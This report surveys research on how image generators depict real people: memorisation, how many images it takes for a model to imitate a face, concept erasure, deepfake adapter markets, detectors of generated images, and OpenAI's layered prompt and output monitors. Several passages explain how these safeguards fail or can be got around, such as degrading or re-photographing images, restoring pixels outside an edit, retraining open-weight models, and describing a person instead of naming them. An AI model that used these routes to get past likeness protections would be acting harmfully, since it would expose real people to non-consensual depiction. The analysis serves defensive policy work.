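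That is about one in every 3,200 of the pictures most likely to be copied. Google's Imagen, a larger model trained for longer on less data, copied 23 of the 1,000 pictures tested.

These figures greatly understate how many people a model can depict. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a clearly recognisable one, but they did not count it as memorised because it was not close to any training photograph. A new picture like this matters at least as much for a likeness policy as a copy would, because a model that has learned Obama's face can put him in scenes that never happened. Verma and colleagues call this "imitation" to distinguish it from copying.

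The number of memorised images also depends heavily on the definition of memorisation. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) found only five pixel-level copies in one version of Stable Diffusion and ten in another. A broader statistical test certified 36 memorised images in version 1.4 and 35 in version 1.5, with 32 in common. The test also certified 30 images in Realistic Vision, which its developers made by training Stable Diffusion further. Version 1.4 had memorised 29 of the same images, which suggests that a model can retain memorised images after further training.

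Ordinary use may not reveal everything a model has stored. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, recovered training images from Stable Diffusion that standard generation rarely produces.

### When copying begins

With a finite set of training pictures, a network that achieved the lowest possible loss would only ever reproduce those pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, investigated why this usually doesn't happen. They trained small models on between 128 and 32,768 celebrity faces, reduced to greyscale squares of 32 by 32 pixels. With their standard network, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces they used. Copying started later with more faces. For n faces, it began after roughly

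300 × n training steps

With 1,000 faces, a developer could stop training anywhere between 100,000 and 300,000 steps and get good pictures without copies. With 10,000 faces, copying would start at about 3 million steps. With fewer than about 330 faces, copying would start before the pictures were good. Larger networks started making good pictures sooner and also started copying sooner.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports the same proportional relationship. It argues that this largely explains why models trained on huge collections rarely copy images, since no developer can afford to train them long enough for copying to begin.

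This explanation is convincing for the typical picture, but Stable Diffusion copied some photographs despite being trained on 160 million pictures, probably because of duplication. Most of the copied pictures appeared at least 100 times in the training data, although Nasr and colleagues had deliberately searched among duplicates. The measure that Bonnaire and colleagues used would also miss such cases. They counted a generated face as a copy if the nearest training picture was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. If the training set contains the same photograph twice, both are equally near, so even a perfect copy isn't counted. The measure would also miss a new portrait of someone whose face the model has learned.

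Removing duplicates reduces copying, according to *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research. But it would leave hundreds of different photographs of a famous actor in the data, which are what a model needs to learn the actor's face.

### How many photographs are enough?

Verma and colleagues tried to estimate the imitation threshold, the smallest number of images of a person from which a model can learn to draw them recognisably. They compared different people within existing models. The direct experiment would be to train the same model repeatedly with different numbers of photographs of one person, but they estimate that this could cost $10 million.

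The researchers chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, ranging from people who barely appeared in the training data to people with tens of thousands of images. For each person, they searched the training captions for the name and used face recognition to discard pictures of anyone else. They then generated 1,000 images of the person and measured how similar the faces were, on average, to those in the training photographs. They sorted the people by number of training photographs and used an algorithm to find the first point at which similarity jumped.

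In Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the jump came at 364 images for celebrities and 234 for politicians. In version 2.1, which has a different text encoder, it came at 527 and 369. Politicians may need fewer because, among people with under 1,000 images, they had about twice as many photographs showing them alone. When 15 participants rated generated images of 40 celebrities, their judgements agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time.

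The thresholds are useful as rough magnitudes, but a model may still learn the face of a person with fewer images. The actor Thandiwe Newton had only 172 images under that name, yet the model drew her far better than others with similar counts. Another 12,177 images carried her earlier professional name, Thandie Newton, and the text encoder treats the two spellings as nearly the same. The method also assumes that every photograph contributes equally, which Cobb's group pictures contradict. Outsiders cannot repeat the count for models with undisclosed training data.

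### Does a generator know whom it has drawn?

It is possible to test whether a model has learned the face that goes with a name, even without a photograph of the person. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *NAMESAKES*, collected 1,269 names from Wikipedia, from global stars to obscure figures, and paired each with an invented near-neighbour, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. They asked four models for four pictures of each name. If a model has learned a face, the four pictures should show much the same person. If it hasn't, it invents faces that fit the apparent sex and ethnicity of the name, and these vary more. With e₁ to e₄ as the face embeddings and ē as their average, the researchers measured the spread:

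δ = ¼ × Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Four identical embeddings give a spread of 0, and four at right angles to one another give 0.75.

A model can also produce consistent faces for a name without having learned that person's face. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that the image generator Midjourney returned nearly the same picture for many unrelated prompts. Alper and colleagues therefore added a second measure, which checks whether a name's average face closely resembles another name's. If it does, the face is probably generic, because a learned face should belong to only one name.

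With both measures, the test distinguished real names from invented ones 79% of the time for the model SDXL, and 90% of the time for the more famous half of the names. Results were weaker for the other three models. For the least famous tenth of the names, the test did little better than chance with any model, as we would expect if the models had learned none of those faces.

Alper and colleagues advise against relying on the test alone for an individual name. The test also cannot distinguish between people who share a name. An unknown man called Michael Jordan might find that a model draws "Michael Jordan" very consistently, but the face it draws is the basketball player's.

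The bigger limitation for a likeness policy is that the test starts from a name, while a service often starts with a finished face that may belong to a real person. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an early version of the image generator sometimes drew public figures in response to prompts as vague as "a famous pop-star". Removing names from prompts did not always prevent this. When a test prompt asked for Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii, ChatGPT replaced his name with "a political leader", and OpenAI presents the result as an example of a public figure appearing without an explicit request. This probably happens because captions with words like "pop star" or "political leader" often accompany pictures of a few heavily photographed people.

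Other models behave similarly but less reliably. *Position* (2024) tested six models with prompts that hinted at a subject without naming it. When the subject was a celebrity, the models usually failed to draw an accurate likeness but sometimes came close.

To measure how often DALL·E 3 drew public figures, OpenAI used a classifier to detect faces, GPT-4 with vision to name them, and human reviewers to check the names. (It later added an output filter.) The generator could not have identified the faces itself, because it outputs only a picture, with no record of whether a face came from one person's photographs or from a blend of thousands. A generated face can also match a real person by chance, without the model having learned that person's face.

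### Taking people out of a model

Developers can try to prevent a model from learning certain faces by removing pictures before training. This works at the extreme: *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier model whose developers removed people from its training data and then could not get it to draw anyone. Few customers would want a model that can't draw people, so most filtering is narrower.

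Creţu and colleagues tested filtering pictures of children out of training data. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found 94% of the pictures that showed a child, which would leave millions in a collection of billions. The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and, for legal and ethical reasons, tested them with a harmless subject, a child wearing glasses. Filtering made the subject harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts were enough to produce it with high probability. The models trained on filtered data were also worse at generating related subjects, such as playgrounds.

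No comparable test exists for removing one named person, but the imitation thresholds allow a rough prediction. If a filter missed 6% of the 12,349 images of Thandiwe Newton, about 740 would remain, more than any threshold Verma and colleagues estimated. For someone with 1,000 images, 60 would remain, probably too few for a model to learn the person's face. Filtering may therefore be least effective for the most famous people. The developer would also need photographs of each person to identify which images to remove.

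In concept erasure, the developer adjusts a finished model's weights until a prompt with a person's name produces somebody else, while trying to leave other subjects unchanged. To erase Taylor Swift, *VisualErase* (2026) trains on 50 pairs of pictures in which another person replaces her but the pose, clothing and scene stay the same. *TEA* (2026) changes the text encoder so that the rest of the model no longer produces the person's face in response to the name.

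The benchmark that *TEA* uses counts an erasure as successful when face recognition fails to identify the celebrity, so a method can score well by drawing no face at all. *TEA* therefore also reports how often a face appears, and its own images contained one at least 96.8% of the time. Erasing one person can also distort others, because all faces share a structure. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) measures this distortion with FID, a score that rises as two sets of images become less alike. When Bruce Lee was erased, the score for pictures of Tom Cruise was 13.11 with an existing method and 5.89 with the paper's new method, so some distortion remained.

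Many methods for erasing a person from an image model mainly break the link between the name and the face. The model may still be able to draw the face, and different wording or other kinds of input may still produce it. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts would not notice. Partial erasure may still prevent many casual requests on a hosted service that controls its users' inputs, but it protects much less when a user has the whole model and can alter it.

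### Faces that users supply

Filtering and erasure both concern faces the model has already learned. Most private people appear in too few captioned pictures for the model to learn their faces, so a prompt with their name produces an invented face. Users can still easily depict them by giving the model pictures of their faces.

A model that can draw millions of different faces may already be able to draw a private person's face if given the right instruction. *MagicNaming* (2024) uses this idea by computing an artificial "name" from a picture of an ordinary person. The name is a set of numbers that the model treats like a celebrity's name, and the model itself doesn't change. Other systems use reference photographs directly or train an adapter.

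The most common kind of adapter is a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. At rank 8, B and A together hold only 16,000, so the adapter is quick to train and its file is small. According to *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026), higher-rank adapters memorise more of their training pictures. Images from a personalised model are meant to look like the person, and *IDDM* (2026) warns that anyone with standard face recognition software could link them to the real person.

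*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable adapters and other model variants for depicting identifiable people, nearly all on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Some creators needed as few as 20 photographs, while a model needs hundreds to learn a face in its original training. In a hand-labelled sample of about 2,000 variants, 96% depicted women. The main count relies on a "Celebrity" tag that uploaders chose themselves, and not everyone under it was famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

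In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, the 4chan study mentioned earlier, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected posts from the forum's "Adult Requests" board over 41 days in early 2026. They identified 24,105 sexual images and videos that they classed as AI-made depictions of real people without consent. Overall, 55.8% depicted non-celebrities (53.5% of images and 60.3% of videos).

These are shares of files, and one person can appear in many files. The researchers used an AI classifier to sort celebrities from others, and it was right for 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors went in one direction, the true share could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. The result differs from the 4.7% in earlier research partly because the researchers looked in different places. One site in the earlier research, MrDeepFakes, allowed only celebrity targets.

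Even so, there is good evidence that private people are now a large share of the targets. On the same board, Cui and colleagues found nearly three times as many requests for non-celebrities as for celebrities. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) sampled 1,000 opening posts there, found that 86.1% asked for synthetic explicit images of someone, and reported that most cases seemed to involve private individuals.

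SDXL, for which users share many celebrity adapters, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images but only 18.2% of the others. For private people, a single photograph is often enough to produce their likeness, because current tools can edit or animate it directly. Blocking every famous name and erasing every famous face would not prevent this.

### Models that run on a user's own computer

Most of the images and videos in the 4chan study came from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download. A commercial detector that estimates which model made a file attributed about 42% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to a model called Wan.

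A company that hosts a generator can check prompts, uploaded photographs and finished pictures on its own servers, but a person who runs an open-weight model at home can leave those checks out. Changes to the weights are more durable, but the user can still train the model further. Creţu and colleagues found that further training could restore a subject even after perfect filtering, and they conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give open-weight models no protection.

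Sites that host adapters can refuse or delete them, but late deletion is less effective. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the sexual model variants shared on the board were available through one archive. Of those, 63% had been deleted from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded elsewhere.

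## Can software tell a photograph from a generated face?

Software can sometimes tell whether a camera or a generator made a picture, even if nobody knows whose face it shows. A forensic detector can examine any image, but it only estimates the origin from statistical traces in the pixels. A provenance signal is metadata or an invisible watermark that a generator, editing tool or camera adds to record an image's origin. This signal can be far more reliable than a detector's estimate, but only if it was added and has survived.

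### From pixels to a verdict

A generated picture can look flawless and still differ from a photograph in its fine detail. Many generators work on a small or compressed version of the picture and then enlarge it, which can leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. MAFDNet, a detector that Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, built and tested, uses several filters to make such patterns stand out from the visible scene. One filter halves the resolution of an image x, enlarges it again and subtracts the result from the original:

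residual = x − enlarge(shrink(x))

Only the detail that shrinking destroyed remains. Other filters isolate edges, texture and differences between the colour channels. A separate part of the detector treats the image as a sum of waves and measures their strength at each scale and in each direction. A neural network combines all these measurements into a score p between 0 and 1. In training, the developers show it labelled examples and adjust it to reduce

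loss = −[y × log p + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a generated image and 0 for a photograph. The finished detector calls an image generated if p is above 0.5.

The network learns whatever separates the photographs from the generated images in its training set, and that difference may have nothing to do with generation. If the photographs were more heavily compressed, the network could learn to recognise compression. In their review of the field, *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026) warn that detectors can learn to recognise how files were handled or how a dataset was put together.

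### Early success with StyleGAN faces

In *Photo forensics for AI-generated faces*, the digital forensics researcher Hany Farid describes a detector for the StyleGAN family of face generators that caught more than 99% of generated faces and misclassified 1% of photographs. It worked because StyleGAN's developers had aligned all the training portraits in the same way, so the generated faces had their eyes in almost the same place. When Farid averaged 400 generated faces, the eyes were still nearly in focus, while the average of 400 LinkedIn profile photographs was a blur.

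The detector learned a small set of template images from 10,000 faces made by each of three StyleGAN versions. It then approximated each new picture as a weighted sum of the templates. The approximation was accurate for StyleGAN faces but not for most photographs, especially around the eyes. The photographs it wrongly flagged happened to have the same position and alignment as StyleGAN faces.

Diffusion models don't align faces like this, and Farid notes that the technique fails on their pictures. The 99% figure therefore applies to one family of generators, and most of the generators that followed work differently.

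### What happens with newer generators

Ding and colleagues collected 126,600 images from 2025 and 2026 versions of 26 generators and paired them with the same number of photographs. They first ran 15 published detectors as their developers released them. Most were right about half the time, no better than guessing, usually because they labeled nearly everything a photograph. Three caught at most 0.2% of the generated images.

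Retraining helped a great deal. After training on 12,660 of these images, MAFDNet classified 88.5% of the rest correctly. But its accuracy fell to 69.8% on *DailyBench* (2026), another collection of recent images, and to 68.3% on a third, Treasure-37. None of the 16 other detectors given the same training was more accurate on either collection.

Many studies report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen generated image a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In *Harnessing CLIP and DINO*, Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors, without retraining them, on 8,807 faces from eight recent generators. The AUCs ranged from 0.33 to 0.60, and the detectors caught between 9% and 44% of the generated faces. Five of the six had AUCs below 0.5, so they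 tended to give real faces higher scores than generated ones.

The best detector reached 0.91 with just five example faces from each generator and an equal number of real faces, and 0.99 with 100 examples from each. This is encouraging for a service that can keep collecting examples, but the test may overstate how well the detectors work. The generated faces came mainly from online galleries and the real ones from older deepfake datasets, so some of the improvement could come from the detectors learning to tell the two sources apart.

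Better methods can also improve detection of images from recent generators. FOX, the detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had an average AUC of 0.934 on 14 generators released after December 2024, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. The best existing method trained on the same data reached 0.888.

An AUC does not show how many mistakes a service would make at a particular threshold. For a rough conversion, suppose that the scores of photographs and generated images follow bell curves of equal width, and that the service allows 1% of photographs to count as generated. Then

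share of generated images caught = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC) − 2.33)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At an AUC of 0.934, the detector would catch about 42% of generated images. An AUC that looks close to perfect can still leave a service with a lot of errors.

The next type of image generator may undo some of this progress. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared diffusion models with multimodal language models, which handle both text and images in one system. Four detectors, two of them commercial, were worse at detecting the language models' pictures. Retraining detectors on pictures from one such model helped little with pictures from others, and longer, more descriptive prompts produced pictures that evaded even the retrained detectors.

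### Compressed and re-photographed images

Pictures rarely reach a service unaltered. People crop and screenshot them, and websites shrink and compress them, all of which can damage the traces that detectors need. *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that tested how well detectors handle such changes. The organisers gathered 108,750 photographs and 185,750 images from 42 generators. In the test sets, they applied one to five random distortions to half of the photographs and half of the generated images. Across the contest they used 36 types of distortion, from blur and noise to attacks that erase watermarks.

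The winning team's detector had an AUC of 0.997 on undistorted images and 0.972 on distorted ones. By the rough conversion above, if 1% of photographs were wrongly flagged as generated, it would catch about 95% of undistorted generated images and 65% of distorted ones. The ninth-place team's detector nearly matched the winner on undistorted images, with 0.995, but fell to 0.834 on distorted ones. A supplier that quotes only results for undistorted images may therefore be hiding a serious weakness.

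These are the best results of the year, and they come from very large detectors. The runner-up combined two models with 14 billion parameters in total and processed about two images per second on a data-centre chip. The contest covered images of every kind and gave no separate error rate for faces. It also doesn't show how well the winner would detect images from a wholly unfamiliar generator. The organisers left commercial generators out of the training set they supplied, but the winning team added its own images from several, including Seedream and Nano Banana Pro, and the contest's data included images from newer models in both families.

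*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), the report on a related contest, warns that people may deliberately degrade deepfakes to exploit a detector's weaknesses.

Re-digitising a picture, for example by photographing it on a screen, gives it a new set of camera traces. Jia and colleagues compiled results for a range of detectors. DRCT correctly classified 89.6% of images overall but only 64.3% of re-digitised ones, while DIRE correctly classified 79.4% overall but only 1.4% of re-digitised ones. GramNet did slightly better on re-digitised images than overall, so the effect depends on which traces a detector uses.

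### Photographs with generated parts

Users often change only part of a photograph, such as the clothes or the background. Most of the scene still comes from a camera, and *DailyBench* notes that these images often have fewer traces of generation spread across the whole image than fully generated ones. Commercial detectors still seemed to handle them well, with accuracy above 90%, until Nebioglu and Bilgiç (2026) investigated why in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*.

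Many inpainting tools compress the whole photograph into a compact code, change part of the code and then decode all of it. This slightly alters every pixel, even outside the edit. Nebioglu and Bilgiç took edited photographs and pasted the original pixels back everywhere outside the edited region. All the generated content was still there, but the accuracy of commercial detectors dropped to about 55%, and that of a detector designed to avoid misleading cues fell from 97.6% to 58.4%, because the detectors had mostly been picking up the effects of decoding.

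This can cause errors in both directions for a likeness policy. If a user replaces the wall behind a colleague, the detector may classify the picture as generated even though the colleague's face came from a camera. It may also classify a picture as a photograph when a user has replaced the face and restored all the other pixels.

Some newer tools mark the part of an image that they classify as edited. This is more useful than a single verdict because a service could check whether the edit touched the face. For the tool in *From Detection to Localization* (2026), the marked and true regions overlapped by 77.8%, measured as their shared area divided by their combined area. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) sensibly pairs edited photographs with their originals, so a detector has to flag the edited version and accept the original.

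### Records made at creation

A provenance signal identifies an image's origin, so nobody has to guess it from traces. The main standard for provenance metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. When a participating tool makes an image, it writes a short record of what it did, computes a digital fingerprint of the file and signs both with a secret key. Anyone who receives the image can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature against a list of trusted signers. If somebody has changed the pixels since the signing, the fingerprints won't match. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot of the image won't include it.

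A watermark is harder to lose because it is in the pixels. Google DeepMind's SynthID makes small changes across the image that its detector can find but viewers don't notice. The two methods complement each other, and OpenAI uses both for its current image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that there is "no single solution to provenance".

Jia and colleagues define the durability of a signal as the probability that software can still read it after the processing an image is likely to go through. Suppose that 60% of generated images come from tools that add a watermark with a durability of 0.9. Then 54% of generated images still have a readable watermark and 46% do not. If half of all uploads are generated, about 32% of the uploads without a readable watermark are generated. A missing watermark therefore does not prove whether an image is real or generated.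 Most photographs never had one, and people who run open-weight models at home can leave it out.

A watermark is good evidence that a particular tool produced the file, but weak evidence that the face is invented, because ChatGPT Images also edits pictures that users upload. A valid C2PA record has the same limit unless it covers the source picture. Some cameras can also sign their photographs, but a camera pointed at a screen would sign a photograph of a generated face.

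### How well people do

People are usually worse than a well-trained detector. In Farid, *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, 315 participants judged StyleGAN2 faces and matching photographs, and 48.2% of their answers were correct. Another 219 people, who received brief training and feedback after every answer, got 59.0% right. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people averaged 54% on a deliberately difficult set of photographs and Midjourney pictures.

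People with exceptional face-recognition skills are a little better at spotting generated faces. *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested super-recognisers, people who score far above average at remembering and matching faces. The super-recognisers caught 41% of StyleGAN3 faces, compared with 30% and 31% in two groups with ordinary ability. When real faces wrongly called generated are also counted, the super-recognisers performed at chance and the other groups below it, so ordinary viewers judged generated faces to be real more often than they did real faces.

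Five minutes of training raised the catch rate to 64% for super-recognisers and 51% for ordinary viewers, who still performed at chance overall. The training covered flaws such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, so it would probably help less with a generator that doesn't make those mistakes. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) found that a 30-minute session covering a wider range of scenes also helped US government analysts.

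People have trouble telling photographs from generated pictures even when they know the person's face, according to *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave ChatGPT photographs of 100 celebrities, without names, and asked for new pictures of the same people. Participants then saw a mixture of photographs and generated pictures, each with the celebrity's name, and correctly judged whether they were real 52% of the time. The researchers estimate that participants who knew a celebrity's face very well recognised 79% of the photographs as real but spotted only 29% of the generated pictures, compared with 59% and 34% for those who didn't know the face. Familiarity seems to have made people more willing to accept any good likeness as real. Giving participants two genuine photographs for comparison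 raised overall accuracy to 58%.

### The upload gate

Suppose a video service lets users upload a face for a character. To allow invented people and protect real ones, it accepts generated faces and refuses photographs. (ByteDance, for example, has separate routes for virtual and real people.) The rule is attractive because it needs no gallery or names, and it would stop someone from uploading an ordinary snapshot of a colleague. It works only if the detector recognises photographs and generated faces don't depict real people.

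Labeling a photograph "generated" is a false alarm when a moderator is looking for deepfakes, but at the gate the same mistake lets a real person's photograph in. Results from Ding and colleagues show how much the rate of this mistake depends on the detector and the test images. LTD, one of the detectors they retrained, caught more generated images than MAFDNet but also labeled many more photographs as generated.

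| Detector | Test images | Photographs the gate would admit | Generated images it would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTD, as released | AIGI-26 | 3.7% | 96.3% |
| LTD, retrained | AIGI-26 | 23.6% | 2.2% |
| LTD, retrained | DailyBench | 90.1% | 6.0% |
| MAFDNet | AIGI-26 | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| MAFDNet | DailyBench | 25.7% | 34.7% |

These collections contain many subjects besides faces, so the rates for portraits could differ. A gate using the retrained LTD would accept almost all invented characters, so it would seem excellent to the users who submitted them, but it would also admit most of the photographs in *DailyBench*. A stricter threshold would admit fewer photographs but refuse more invented characters. Even with the winning NTIRE detector, the rough conversion suggests that a gate admitting 1% of distorted photographs would refuse about 35% of distorted generated images.

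The gate also gives people a reason to add signs of generation to a real photograph, whereas someone spreading a deepfake as news wants to remove them. An ordinary edit with an AI tool may add enough of them, given what Nebioglu and Bilgiç found about traces outside the edited region. Checking for a watermark instead would not solve this, because an editing tool may also watermark a real person's photograph.

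Even with a perfect detector, a gate that blocks photographs and admits generated faces would let through the generated celebrities from the study by Kramer and colleagues. It would also let through a private person's likeness if a user first made a new portrait from that person's photograph with another generator. An invented face can also match a stranger by chance. And the gate would block photographs that people upload of themselves, even when they are happy to appear.

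Jia and colleagues argue that the strength of the evidence should match the consequences of acting on it. By that standard, it is reasonable to ask the user about consent when software classifies a face as a photograph, but a "generated" verdict gives the service little reason to skip the question. If the service made the character itself, its own records of prompts, uploads and adapters are better evidence. If the face came from elsewhere, the service would need a trustworthy record of those inputs, which a watermark identifying only the generator does not provide.

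## What checks do image services run on faces?

A company that hosts an image generator can check the user's prompt, any photograph the user uploads, and the generated image before the user sees it. Large services check several of these, since one check may catch what another misses. Most of the checks look for harmful content, and only some depend on who is in the picture.

### One request, from upload to output

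Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a colleague and writes, "Show her passed out at her desk with an empty bottle." The colleague isn't famous and knows nothing about it. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, published in September 2026, describes the checks such a request would go through.

A language model first screens the request and can block it before the image generator starts. A name, a job title or a phrase such as "my ex-wife" can reveal a lot about the person's identity. Here the text contains only "her", which could equally refer to an invented character.

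If the request gets through, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the photograph. It handles both images and text. Software can estimate from the photograph alone whether the face looks realistic and whether the person is an adult, and a service with a gallery can search it for a match. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which covers the image generator added to ChatGPT in March 2025, also describes a check that compares uploads with known child sexual abuse material. This check looks for pictures already on file, so it doesn't need to recognise anyone. An ordinary office portrait of an adult would pass all of these checks.

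The service also checks the photograph and instruction together for malicious edits, and this check should flag the request. The portrait is harmless and the instruction could describe a scene from a novel, but together they would produce a humiliating picture of someone who probably exists. The model still can't identify her or determine whether she requested the picture herself as a joke for her leaving party.

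During generation, the system may change what the user asked for. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that reasons about a request before making the picture. OpenAI trained this mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones, so a user who asks for a harmful picture of a colleague might instead get one of the colleague looking tired beside a cup of coffee.

Finally, the safety model examines the finished picture and can withhold it. This helps catch celebrities who appear even though nobody named them, as sometimes happened in early versions of DALL·E 3. It does little to identify a private person, because without the original photograph for comparison, the colleague looks like any woman the generator might have invented.

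### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is to block every realistic face. It requires only a classifier that recognises realistic people, not a gallery of known faces or a list of names. OpenAI built such a classifier for its March 2025 generator, mainly to protect children. It sorts uploads by whether they contain a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or neither. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, it found 99% of the pictures that contained a photorealistic person, and 90.5% of the pictures it flagged did contain one. This implies about 210 false alarms among some 2,000 pictures without a photorealistic person, or roughly one in ten.

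The classifier was much worse at telling adults from children. It labelled only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults correctly. Since it rarely failed to detect a person, it must have labelled about a fifth of the adults as children. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. At launch, the service did not allow edits to realistic pictures of children, so these errors would have stopped some adults from editing photographs of themselves.

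Even a perfect version of this classifier would not separate real people from invented ones. A photorealistic synthetic face belongs in the "photorealistic adult" class, so a service that blocked the whole class would block invented people as well as real ones, but would still allow a recognisable cartoon of a real person.

A service can instead block only the faces or names on a list of public figures. This allows most invented characters but doesn't protect the colleague, and it can block people who merely share a celebrity's name or features. According to a reply in the developer forum thread *My AI-generated image looks like Jennifer Lawrence?*, generic prompts such as "beautiful woman" often produce faces that resemble famous actors and set off Google's filters. A list of faces also doesn't record who has given permission. A developer, Xerost, reports in *Licensed celebrity likeness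 blocked by "prominent individuals" filter* that a Google video model rejected a photograph of an artist who had licensed that use.

Someone also has to decide who is famous enough for the list. Joanne Jang, who then led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025) that the company did not want to judge who was "important enough".

Services can also judge whether a request is harmful, regardless of who is in the picture. This gives a colleague and a president the same protection, and the service doesn't need to recognise either. It works best for sexual or humiliating images, where the content itself suggests harm.

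A harm check works less well when the harm isn't visible. OpenAI acknowledges that people may use its generator to harass someone "in ways that would only be apparent to the intended recipient". A safety model might not flag a picture of the colleague outside a particular clinic, even if she would recognize it as harassment. The rule also permits harmless edits that she never agreed to, such as putting her in an advertisement for a coffee shop. If Kirkpatrick is right that a deepfake wrongs people by overriding their authority over their own image, a harm check will miss that wrong. It may also wrongly refuse an actor who wants a gory picture of herself for a horror film poster.

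### How OpenAI moved from a blocklist to an opt-out

In October 2023, OpenAI tried to stop DALL·E 3 from generating any pictures of public figures. ChatGPT could refuse a request or replace the person's name with a description, a blocklist caught particular names, and a classifier checked the finished images for public figures. The company added several of these measures after a trial in which about 3,500 images contained public figures, less than 2.6% of the total.

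In one of OpenAI's two tests of the result, GPT-4 wrote 500 prompts asking for public figures. The early system produced a public figure in 2.5% of the images, and the launch version produced none. With zero in 500, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or higher if the system refused some prompts and so produced fewer images.

The other test used 500 prompts from the trial that had seemed especially likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them and the image system blocked another 29.0%. About 0.7% produced a public figure, or roughly 2% of the images that got through. These rates are low, but achieving them meant turning down nearly 63% of the prompts, and OpenAI did not report how many of those would have produced harmless images.

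In March 2025 OpenAI began allowing its new image generator to depict adult public figures, under the same restrictions that applied to edited photographs of anyone else, including bans on erotic images and on some violent and hateful ones. Public figures could opt out. OpenAI said the change would allow educational, historical and satirical pictures that DALL·E 3 had blocked.

Jang presents the opt-out as a way to let people decide for themselves. The company doesn't have to rank people by fame, but the person depicted has to know that the generator exists and ask for an exemption. The service also still needs to recognise people. If the opt-out list contains only names, a user can get around it by describing the person or uploading a photograph. If it contains faces, the service has to compare new pictures with them, which is the same gallery search as before with a smaller gallery. OpenAI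 does not explain in the addendum which method it uses.

The addendum also gives figures for the trade-off between missed violations and wrong refusals. OpenAI turned thousands of conversations with outside testers into an automated test. With only the checks on prompts and outputs, 4.5% of the results violated policy, and the system wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could also refuse, violations fell to 2.9%, but wrong refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble real use, the same change lowered violations only from 7.1% to 6.8% and raised wrong refusals only from 0.4% to 0.7%. That second test used only text, so it doesn't show how the system handles uploaded faces.

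### What the safety monitor catches

OpenAI's March 2025 system used a multimodal reasoning model to monitor its outputs. By Images 2.0, in April 2026, the monitor also checked text and uploaded images before generation. OpenAI tested the system with prompts designed to produce images that violated its policies. It combined ten judgements from an automated grader into a consensus on whether each image was a violation, then counted how many of the violating images its checks would have caught.

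| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

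Users would have seen a violating image about equally often in either mode. The share of violating images that both checks missed was three times as high in thinking mode, but thinking mode produced far fewer violating images because it turned many of the requests into safe ones.

The figures also show why it helps to have two checks. If the checks failed independently, the share missed by both would be the product of their separate miss rates:

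standard mode: 22.8% × 12.7% = 2.9%

thinking mode: 52.2% × 23.1% = 12.0%

The actual shares, 3.9% and 12.5%, are only slightly higher, so for violations in general the second check adds almost as much as an unrelated one would. There is less reason to expect this for likenesses of private people, because if neither the prompt nor the picture identifies the person, both checks lack the same information and will tend to fail together.

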